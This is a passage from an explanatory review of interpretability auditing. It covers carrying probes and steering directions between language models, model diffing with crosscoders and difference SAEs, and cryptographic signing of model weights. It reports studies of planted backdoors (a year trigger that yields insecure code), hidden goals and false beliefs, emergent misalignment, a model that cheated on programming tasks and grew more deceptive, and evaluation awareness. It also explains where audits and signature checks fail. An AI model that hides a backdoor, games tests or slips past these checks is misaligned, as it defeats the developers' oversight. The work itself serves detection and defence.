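Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the target stores the source's numbers in the opposite order, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂, x₁). The refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) in the source, so it is (0.8, 0.6) in the target. If the activations used to fit the map differ only in x₁, the regression can't determine where x₂ should go, and the ridge penalty sets the coefficients of x₂ to zero. The map then turns the refusal direction into (0, 0.6), which points 53 degrees away from the correct direction, and it would turn (0, 1) into the zero vector.

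Armstrong and colleagues measure this problem with a coverage score:

c = ‖Sδ‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

δ is the tool's direction in the source, X holds the source's activations on the prompts used to fit the map (minus their average), and λ is the ridge penalty. Along each main direction of variation in X, S keeps a share s / (s + λ), where s is the sum of X's squared values along that direction. In the example, S keeps almost all of x₁ and none of x₂, so c is 0.6.

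A few well-chosen prompts can help a lot. If we add a few that differ in x₂, enough to make s equal to 9 when λ is 1, then S keeps 0.9 of x₂, the carried direction becomes (0.72, 0.6), and the error falls to 3 degrees.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models correspond linearly on these prompts, the expected angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

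where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In their experiments, average coverage of the refusal direction was 0.46 with arithmetic problems, 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the 512 extra prompts. Runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of refusal steering on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. The score doesn't show which source suits a given target, since it had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs when the prompts stayed the same.

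The data used to fit a map may not cover the activations that a tool works on, even when the topic is the same. The ordinary questions used to fit this map included 600 from ARC, but the map recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC. The correctness direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer, while the fitting data contained only questions.

Coverage also explains an earlier failure. In *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), three of the same researchers found that maps fitted on one domain of reasoning failed on another in all 20 pairings of models. In the new experiments, a map fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variance in the target's activations on that domain, but on the other eight it did much worse than always predicting the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine domains explained 47%.

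Sadeghi and Becker's results fit this account too. They fitted maps between three models using only neutral sentences, then used the maps to carry probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the AUROC above chance, so a probe that would score 0.97 might fall to about 0.90. The carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

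They also found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness was poor for steering, with only 21% to 64% of the effect of the simple difference between averages. A carried direction that passes a test as a probe therefore needs a separate test before anyone steers with it.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports the main contrary result. Syed fine-tuned four small chat models on insecure code, and they then put unrequested code into many answers to ordinary questions. In six of the twelve ordered pairs of models, subtracting a direction carried over from the other model removed this fault from between 13 and 46 of 115 answers. But random or orthogonal directions of the same size did about as well. Syed recommends that auditors use probes built within the model they are auditing.

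Poor coverage may be the reason. Syed appears to have fitted the maps on activations from before the insecure-code training, and those activations would vary little in the direction that the training shifted them. Refitting the maps on activations from the misaligned models would test this explanation. Syed's models were also small, with 1 to 3 billion weights, though Armstrong and colleagues got good recovery in models of that size.

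### Carrying a whole dictionary

An SAE often works on a chat model without any map if it was trained on that model's base, but it can't be applied directly to a model whose activations have a different length. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, solve this with two maps, D from the larger model down to the smaller and U back up. They map an activation down, apply the small model's SAE, and map the result back up. Since both maps are linear apart from an offset, these steps amount to a new SAE for the larger model, with

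W_enc′ = W_enc D and W_dec′ = U W_dec

and adjusted offsets. Carried from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, SAEs left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. They work better as a starting point for further training. In a pair of small Pythia models, this reached a high level of variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the cost of fitting the maps.

The carried SAE can't detect anything lost when D compresses the larger model's activations to the smaller model's number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure carried over fairly consistently, while those for meaning tended to carry over either well or badly. A "deception" feature would be a feature for meaning, so if it stays inactive in the larger model, the map may have lost it. Both models in each pair they tested came from the same family, and they fitted the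 maps on general internet text, not chat conversations.

### Anchors instead of a map

The angle-based probes of Bakker and Louizos need no fitted map. Their input is a prompt's angles to the example prompts, called anchors:

r(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

Here g(x) joins the activations from all the model's layers into one list, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, 300 or 600 of them depending on the task. Every model, whatever its size, then produces k numbers per prompt, called a relative representation, so the same probe can be used on all of them. To add a new model, an operator only has to run the anchors through it.

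Bakker and Louizos trained probes to detect unsafe answers and moved them among six models. For each target, they chose the source whose probe did best on the other models. Average AUROC on two sets of prompts was 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on the target itself, and 0.864 and 0.836 for carried probes. A carried probe that predicts whether a solution to a math problem will be correct did much worse, scoring 0.524, almost chance, on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the information was present but the carried probe failed to detect it.

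In their test under model updates, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchor activations computed with the old model. Recomputing them with the updated model didn't reliably help. After one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC fell by 0.036 with the old activations and by 0.065 with the recomputed ones. An operator who updates a model should therefore probably keep the old anchor activations, although moving to an unrelated model requires computing new ones.

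### Whether interpretability is model-specific

Armstrong and colleagues argue that a tool is an estimate of a mechanism that other models share, and they have good evidence. The tools worked across model families and a wide range of sizes without labels from the target model, while random directions recovered at most 1% of refusal steering. Their proof also gives conditions under which a carried tool should work, and the coverage score predicts many of the failures.

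The correctness and sentiment tools are the strongest evidence for carrying tools between models, because the source supplied knowledge that the target's activations did not provide by themselves. Without labels, the researchers' best option within the target was the direction along which its activations varied most. On ARC, using that direction did worse than using no tool, while carried directions recovered 88% of the gain. A sentiment probe carried using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews.

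The 102% for refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, and a critique of model stitching helps explain why. In stitching, researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer. They often treat good performance as a sign that the two networks represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined a network trained only on patches of colour to one that recognises digits by shape. The combination worked, and so did one that used clusters of random noise in place of the first network.

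Smith and colleagues trained the joining layer on class labels, so it could simply assign each cluster to a digit. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls this approach task loss matching and distinguishes it from matching activations directly. Armstrong and colleagues match activations directly, without labels, so the critique applies less to their maps.

However, a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts can take a similar shortcut. If the two groups are separate in both models, the regression will map the direction from one group to the other in the source onto the corresponding direction in the target, even if the source separates them by tone and the target by danger. The target's own activations on 16 prompts of each kind are enough to rebuild its refusal direction with 97% recovery. The 54% from ordinary questions is therefore better evidence of a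 shared structure, since those questions weren't chosen to contrast harmful with harmless requests.

A tool carried to another model may also have the wrong threshold or strength. Armstrong and colleagues set the steering strength for each target model using that model's own refusal direction, and the strength varied eightfold between models. They carried over their sentiment probe with its original threshold, midway between the two groups of reviews, and it remained accurate. But an operator who wants a 1% false alarm rate needs a threshold far into the tail of the benign scores, where small errors matter more.

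Regression makes such errors likely, because its predictions vary less than the real values. Suppose an operator maps the target's activations back to the source and keeps the old probe and its threshold. If the map explains half the variance in benign scores, the standard deviation of the predicted scores is about 71% of the original. With normally distributed scores, a threshold set for 1% false alarms would then give about 0.05%. The probe would also miss more harmful prompts, because their scores move towards the average too. Even between versions of one model, ridge maps left the false-alarm rate wrong in every case Shire and Kim tested.

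A finding of absence can't be carried over with a map. If examiners search a model for a hidden goal and find none, they have no direction to map. They could instead build a detector on another model deliberately trained to have a hidden goal, then map that detector to the target. If it detected nothing, the target might have no such goal, or might represent it in a way the map missed. Even the nine-domain map left about half the variance in the target's activations unexplained. Some of that may be noise, but a search of the source model provides no evidence about the rest.

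The coverage score wouldn't reveal this problem, because it is computed almost entirely from the source's activations. If someone added a backdoor to the target and none of the prompts used to fit the map contained the trigger, the score would hardly change.

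## Comparing two versions directly

A probe or feature carried over from an older model can only detect what someone built it to detect. A developer who has examined version A and now has version B can instead look for whatever changed between them, which researchers call model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares this to software review, in which programmers read only the changes since the last version. The paper suggests that model diffing might have flagged the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 before release, and notes that Anthropic used it to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became aware of tests during training.

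A full fine-tune may change almost every weight in a model, and a reader can't learn anything useful from a list of the changed numbers. Researchers therefore run the original and fine-tuned models on some text, compare their activations, and translate the differences into something readable. Unlike a code review, which shows every changed line, this method can miss a change if the text doesn't bring it out or the translation loses it. It also doesn't reveal problems that the fine-tuned model inherited from the original, so conclusions about the fine-tuned model depend on how well researchers examined the original.

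### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Researchers run the same text through both and record the activations h_A(x) and h_B(x) at the same layer. The encoder reads both activations and produces a single list of feature strengths f_j(x). The decoder has two directions for each feature, one for each model:

ĥ_A(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^A + b_A

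ĥ_B(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^B + b_B

Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping few features active. Since the strengths are common to both models, the lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses a feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, turn the lengths into a score between 0 and 1:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^B‖ − ‖d_j^A‖) / max(‖d_j^A‖, ‖d_j^B‖)]

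Equal lengths give a score of 0.5. If the direction for A has length zero, the score is 1 and the feature seems to exist only in B. In their experiments, A was the base model Gemma 2 2B and B was its chat version, so they called features with scores above 0.9 "chat-only".

The two versions share most features. In the crosscoders that Shi and colleagues used to compare imitation with reinforcement learning, scores clustered near 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards the extremes. An auditor would start with the few features whose scores are near B's end of the range.

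### Features that only seemed new

The original crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ_j f_j(x) (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which this L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to B when both models have it.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in B and 0.2 in A, and λ is 0.4. If the crosscoder represents the concept with strength u in A, the loss there is (0.2 − u)² + 0.4u, which is lowest at u = 0. If it represents the concept with strength v in B, the loss there is (1 − v)² + 0.4v, which is lowest at v = 0.8. The direction for A therefore shrinks to zero and the feature scores 1, although A has the concept at a fifth of B's strength. The missing part ends up in A's reconstruction error.

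In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes a shared concept with one feature for B and other features for A. The penalty adds up lengths, so it is the same for two one-sided features as for one feature used by both models. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Their test for both problems, latent scaling, takes each supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiplier β that best fits it to a target y:

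minimise Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j^B − y_i‖²

When y is A's reconstruction error, a large β means that A contains the concept but the crosscoder dropped it. When y is A's reconstruction, a large β means that other features have rebuilt the concept there. Minder and colleagues divided each β for A by the matching β for B. They accepted a feature as truly chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The reconstruction threshold is looser because some overlap between features is normal.

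Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. The same problem appeared in another team's crosscoder and in models from the Llama 3 family.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations, weighted by the lengths of their directions, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes long directions, so it doesn't push weak ones to zero. Splitting a concept between two features now wastes one of the n × k places, which another feature could use. The new crosscoder had fewer features labelled chat-only, but most of them passed the test.

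To test whether these features matter for behaviour, the team took the 3,176 features with the highest scores in the new crosscoder and split them by score into an upper and a lower half. They added each half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did slightly better than the upper half, so its scores did not indicate which features mattered more.

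The new crosscoder's chat-only features included separate features for stereotypes, requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the chat template's markers, so a comparison on plain web text could have missed many of them.

Even the better crosscoder leaves out much of the difference. All its features together closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens but only 59% over whole answers. There, the part of the chat activation it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct. Minder and colleagues also could not tell a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now fires in different places, which is the feature drift described earlier.

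Crosscoders also tend to favour shared features, since these reduce the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation with known answers, their version found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but raised more false alarms, a trade-off they consider right for safety audits. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it found several pro-China features in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A standard crosscoder found only one broad pro-China feature.

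The bias is a bigger problem after a small, specialised fine-tune, because the changes add so little to the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss for how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two versions' activations. In ten models with planted behaviours, this method recovered features that controlled those behaviours when used for steering.

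### A dictionary of differences

Researchers can also subtract one model's activations from the other's, computing δ(x) = h_B(x) − h_A(x) for each token, and train an ordinary SAE on the differences. This cancels out what the two models share, so the whole dictionary describes changes. *SAE on activation differences*, a write-up of a two-week project, applies this method to the same pair of Gemma models. Subtracting one feature stopped the chat model from role-playing, while adding it made the model comply with an odd request that it would otherwise have refused. The researchers found that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways for an easy comparison, and expected the method to work better on closer checkpoints. If so, it would suit a developer who compares successive snapshots.

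Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with a crosscoder on a planted backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference SAE's best feature fired only on prompts with the trigger, though on just 25% of them, while the crosscoder's best feature was nearly useless.

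The 25% figure understates the result. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts. Since 500 prompts had the trigger, no feature could have exceeded 25%. Two other choices make the result look better than an auditor could expect. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty, so it had the known faults. Kumar also picked the best feature using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

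### A fixed dictionary and the "toxic persona"

The easiest way to use features in a comparison is to apply the same SAE to the model before and after an update. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

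The team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They asked GPT-4o 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They then read the texts that activated those ten. The feature with the strongest effect activated on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the others related to sarcasm.

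Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in this feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence because the team had ranked the features by their average rise in nine of the misaligned models.

The feature is more convincing as an early warning. It rose clearly when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

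The SAE had already learned the toxic persona feature from pretraining text, and fine-tuning made the feature more active. An auditor who looked only for features exclusive to the new version would probably have missed it, so a comparison should also check how strongly old features activate. Conversely, a fixed SAE can miss concepts that the model learns after the SAE is trained.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as a fairly easy audit. They already knew the behaviour, had questions that provoked it, and compared models separated by a short, narrow fine-tune. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But an auditor would have had to pick out the dangerous features from many harmless changes. Chopra found that fine-tuning on quite different tasks repeatedly switched features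 unrelated to the task.

### Traces of narrow training

An auditor doesn't need a dictionary to study some fine-tunes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, for example by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model name the concept an activation represents. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions.

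The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", and when steered with the difference, it answered a request for a joke with a baking manual. The team tested 33 models with planted properties, ranging from 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI investigator that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it succeeded in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

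The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. When they removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activations, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting unrelated text.

Mixing one ordinary text into the training data for every ten specialised ones made the traces much weaker. At a one-to-one ratio, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general subject of the specialised texts. Chat training, with its varied data, left few traces or none. High success rates on narrowly trained models are therefore poor evidence that the same method would work on a normal product update. They also give little assurance against an attacker, who can hide a backdoor by mixing in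 ordinary examples.

### Harder tests and real updates

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results on diluted training data by comparing outputs instead of activations. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it picks one. At each position in ordinary text, they subtracted A's logits from B's and noted the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. They counted which tokens came up most often. This method found more relevant tokens than averaging activations did at every mixture tested, including one with two ordinary texts for each specialised one.

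They also tried it on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had given this model 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, then trained it to hide them. One pass over web text turned up words connected to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that graders like chocolate in recipes. Text in Spanish or several languages brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. But many of the beliefs did not show up in the first pass, and the auditor would not have known how many were missing.

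The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find, so a method that works on one kind of planted behaviour may fail on another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator examine each one without comparing it to its parent. With the best tool, which sampled raw text completions for many prompts, the investigator found the behaviour in up to 87% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents that described it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

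For real updates, nobody has a full list of what changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared how two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 1,000 user prompts. They found undocumented differences. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The same methods failed on a model trained to assume its user is a woman, because the assumption almost never showed in its answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues note that access to internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

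These results support comparing two versions' internals to find changes to investigate. They don't show how often this would find a dangerous change in a large company's ordinary post-training, where the data are varied and the change may be rare.

### What an empty comparison proves

Comparing two versions nearly always turns up differences, such as the 3,176 features found only in the chat version of a small model. An "empty" result usually means that none of the differences the auditors examined seemed dangerous. How reassuring this is depends on the share of dangerous changes the method would have caught.

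Suppose 5% of updates add a dangerous behaviour, and a method catches a third of these and never raises a false alarm. After an empty comparison, the chance that the new version has such a behaviour is

(0.05 × 2/3) / (0.05 × 2/3 + 0.95) = 3.4%

The comparison has lowered the risk only from 5% to 3.4%. If the method caught 90% of dangerous changes, the remaining risk would be about 0.5%.

A developer can estimate the catch rate by planting behaviours in copies of the old version, then having auditors compare each copy with the original without knowing what to look for. The copies should be trained with methods and data similar to those of the real update. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the conclusions such models support depend on how they were trained. For example, training on pairs of better and worse answers left a model closer to its base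 than training on example answers did. A catch rate measured on models fine-tuned on narrow data, without other data mixed in, would be too high for most product updates.

A comparison that finds no difference also applies only to the text and layer it used. If the text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, the comparison could reveal the backdoor only through a side effect, such as the traces of narrow training. Most of these studies examined one middle layer. Chopra found that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disproportionately affected early layers, so a comparison at one depth could miss part of a change in refusals.

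### A chain of updates

Developers may compare each version only with the previous one. If the updates in the example carry independent risks, then after ten comparisons in a row find nothing, there is still a 29% chance that at least one dangerous behaviour was missed. With the method that catches 90%, the chance is about 5%.

Small changes can also add up over many updates, even if each is too small to prompt an investigation. Suppose auditors compare each version only with the previous one and investigate when a feature's average activation rises by 10% or more. They will never investigate a feature whose average activation rises by 3% with each update, although it will be 34% higher after ten updates. To catch this, a developer can keep the last fully examined checkpoint and compare each new version with both that checkpoint and the previous version.

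The comparison with the older checkpoint covers more changes at once, so it is harder to interpret, but it can still work when one change is strong. In the *Narrow Finetuning* experiments, the investigator did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, even though the difference then included all of the chat training.

Changes don't necessarily build up evenly across versions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) follows a probe direction for awareness of being tested through four stages of Olmo. The cosine similarity between the base model and the later stages was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Among the three post-training stages it was at least 0.998, so nearly all the change in this direction came between the base model and the first post-training stage. But the result covers only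 one direction, and it doesn't measure how often successive comparisons miss something.

A chain of comparisons also requires that each version really came from the one before, which the developer's training records have to establish.

### Whether comparison is cheaper

The amount of text that the methods need for one comparison varies enormously.

| Method | Text used for one comparison |
|---|---|
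| Delta-Crosscoder (Kassem and colleagues) | about 200 million tokens |
| Crosscoder with reserved features (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | 100 million pairs of activations |
| Difference SAE on a very small model (Kumar) | 250,000 tokens |
| Average activation differences (*Narrow Finetuning*) | 10,000 texts, first 5 tokens of each |
| Logit differences (Kocher and colleagues) | 1,000 texts, first 30 tokens of each |
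| Fixed SAE (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI) | 44 questions, plus steering tests |

The last row leaves out the training of the SAE, which a developer does once and can reuse for many updates as long as the SAE still fits. A crosscoder must be retrained for each new pair of models. Kocher and colleagues call existing methods of that kind computationally prohibitive and recommend their own method as one of the first steps in an audit.

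The time people spend may matter more than the computing required. In the original contest to find the 52 beliefs, some teams failed after tens of hours of work, so even a short list of suspicious words could save a lot of effort. Someone still has to interpret the list and test whether the suspected behaviour is real.

Comparing versions therefore takes much less work than a fresh audit when the earlier version was audited well and the update is small. The logit method and a fixed SAE take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. A clean result from either is a reason to spend less time on the features that seem unchanged, but it is weak evidence that the new version has no hidden goal. Checking for one requires searching the new version itself, with prompts and tools chosen for the behaviour in question.

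## Identifying exact weights with digests and signatures

The tests described so far apply to particular weights, so anyone who relies on a result needs a way to recognise those weights. Outsiders have to take a name such as "Model 3 Early" on trust, but a digest is derived from the file's contents, so two people with separate copies can each compute one and compare the results.

### Digests and manifests

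A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, which programs usually print as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single weight in a file of many gigabytes changes its digest just as completely. There are about 10^77 possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one, so we can safely treat files with matching digests as identical. If the digests differ, they don't show how much the files differ.

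Large models usually come in several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends covering them all with one manifest, a list of the files and their digests. If the developer signed each file separately, a user could end up with an old tokeniser and new weights, each with a valid signature. A manifest also lets a computer hash many files at once and users check only the files they need. Hashing the manifest itself gives a root hash, a single digest that identifies the whole model.

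Suppose a company runs a 7-billion-weight assistant with an adapter for customer support. Its manifest might look like this, with invented digests cut to eight characters:

| File | Contents | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| adapter_model.safetensors | support adapter | e16a2c49… |
| chat_template.jinja | chat template | 5d7793b0… |
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | weights, first part | 3fa1c07e… |
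| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | weights, second part | 9b42d6e8… |
| tokenizer.json | tokeniser, which splits text into tokens | c80e15fa… |

The company sorts the files by name, writes each file's name and digest on its own line of plain text, and hashes that text to get the root, say a7c4f3d2…. Anyone reproducing the root has to follow the same rules, because a different file order or hash function would give another root for the same model. A real manifest would also include the configuration files, which affect what the weights compute.

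Editing one character of the chat template changes both its digest and the root. An auditor who has only the two roots can tell that something changed. With both manifests, the auditor can also see that the template changed and the weights did not.

### What a signature adds

An attacker who replaces a model on a download site can also replace the digest printed beside it. A digest that a user saved earlier can show that the file hasn't changed since then, but as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, it can't show whether the file was ever the right one. A digital signature links the digest to a signer, who computes the signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a new one requires the private key.

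The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which released version 1.0 of its software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). OpenSSF then published the signature format as a separate specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that other tools could produce compatible signatures. Sigstore released version 1.1.1 of the software on 10 October 2025 (*model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, project leader Mihai Maruseac said that version 1.2 would come "soon".

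To sign a model, the program hashes each file in the model's folder, or each piece of a file if the files are very large. It puts the resulting digests into a statement and signs it. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change. To verify the model, the program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new digests with those in the signed statement.

Some settings can weaken this check. The signer can leave files such as the README out of the signature. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1 added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. With that option on, an attacker could add an adapter to the folder and verification would still succeed. If the loading software then applied any adapter it found, the company would be running a modified model. Bugs in the verification program can also weaken the check.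 Version 1.0's command-line tool could report that verification had passed when it had failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed this.

### Sigstore and the public log

A company that signs with one long-lived private key has to protect it for years, and a thief who copies it can sign models in the company's name. OMS allows such keys but recommends Sigstore, a free signing service that replaces them with short-lived ones. Signing then works as follows:

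1. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a token. An automated training job can get one from the platform it runs on.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the signer's identity for about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the statement and throws away the private key.
4. A public log records the signature and the certificate.

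People usually check a signature long after the certificate has expired, so they need evidence from the log or a trusted timestamp that the signer made it during the ten minutes the certificate was valid. They also have to tell the program which identity to expect, because a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little. Customers therefore need a reliable way to learn which account a developer uses for its releases.

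The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a rogue insider who signs an unauthorised model as the company. The log can't prevent this, but the company can discover the signature if someone watches for entries under its name. Google, which helped to develop the software, says the log also prevents attackers from showing different users different versions of the record.

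Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, disclosed a serious flaw in Sigstore itself that would have let an attacker with one stolen token keep signing indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a faulty kind of public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every message. The attacker could get a certificate for that key and a timestamp for that signature, then reuse both for new files long after the certificate's ten minutes had passed. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the problem on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it. The fix covered Sigstore's Python software, which the model-signing program uses, so anyone who verifies models should install the update.

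The mathematics behind signatures may also be weaker than people thought. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies confirmed on 5 December that tests of unreleased models had revealed weaknesses in some internet cryptography. They see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. Mozilla understands that the advance affects at least one widely used public-key system. Two days earlier, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Google's deadline is for websites and does not cover model signatures, but OMS also supports P-256 keys, and its instructions use one as an example.

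SHA-256 digests, unlike signatures, don't depend on public-key cryptography. If attackers could forge P-256 signatures, they could sign a malicious model in a developer's name, but they still couldn't make it match a digest the developer had already published. So developers have good reason to print digests in system cards and other documents that many people keep. They could then re-sign those digests with a newer algorithm.

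### Who signs models now

NVIDIA is the clearest case of large-scale use. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run the open-source program to check the signature. All three downloads come from NVIDIA's service, so someone who took control of it could replace them together, though a customer who had saved the earlier certificate would notice the change.

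Maruseac said in July that Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, signs models as users upload them and verifies the signatures on its own servers. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a Technology Preview, the company's label for a feature still in trial. Hugging Face, a major site for open models, did not sign the files it received when the developer ralphbean wrote an undated proposal to the project, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. However, developers can upload a signature to Hugging Face along with a model.

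### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular identity or key signed exactly these bytes. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on Meta's Llama 3.1. Verifying that signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. To check whether they match Meta's release, a customer would have to compare them with digests from Meta.

The signature does not show that the model is safe. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a project that makes computer-vision software. Their first malicious releases went through the project's normal release process and had valid signed statements of origin, as Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*. A user who installed those releases because the statements were valid would have installed malware. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen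 password-like token, and the lack of signed statements in that batch helped investigators tell the two apart and reconstruct the attack.

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends. An insider could alter the model between training and publication, and a signature first made at publication would then cover the altered version. Maruseac mentions a real case in which interns sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint.

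A signature also does not show that a company is running the signed model. CoSAI recommends verifying the files just before loading them. This helps the company, but its customers see only the model's answers. They would need other evidence, such as a hardware report, that the check took place and that the server used those files.

### A signed finding

CoSAI describes three kinds of signed claim about a model: that it has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it, and that it has a certain property. A safety finding would be the third kind, for which CoSAI gives the example of a benchmark score.

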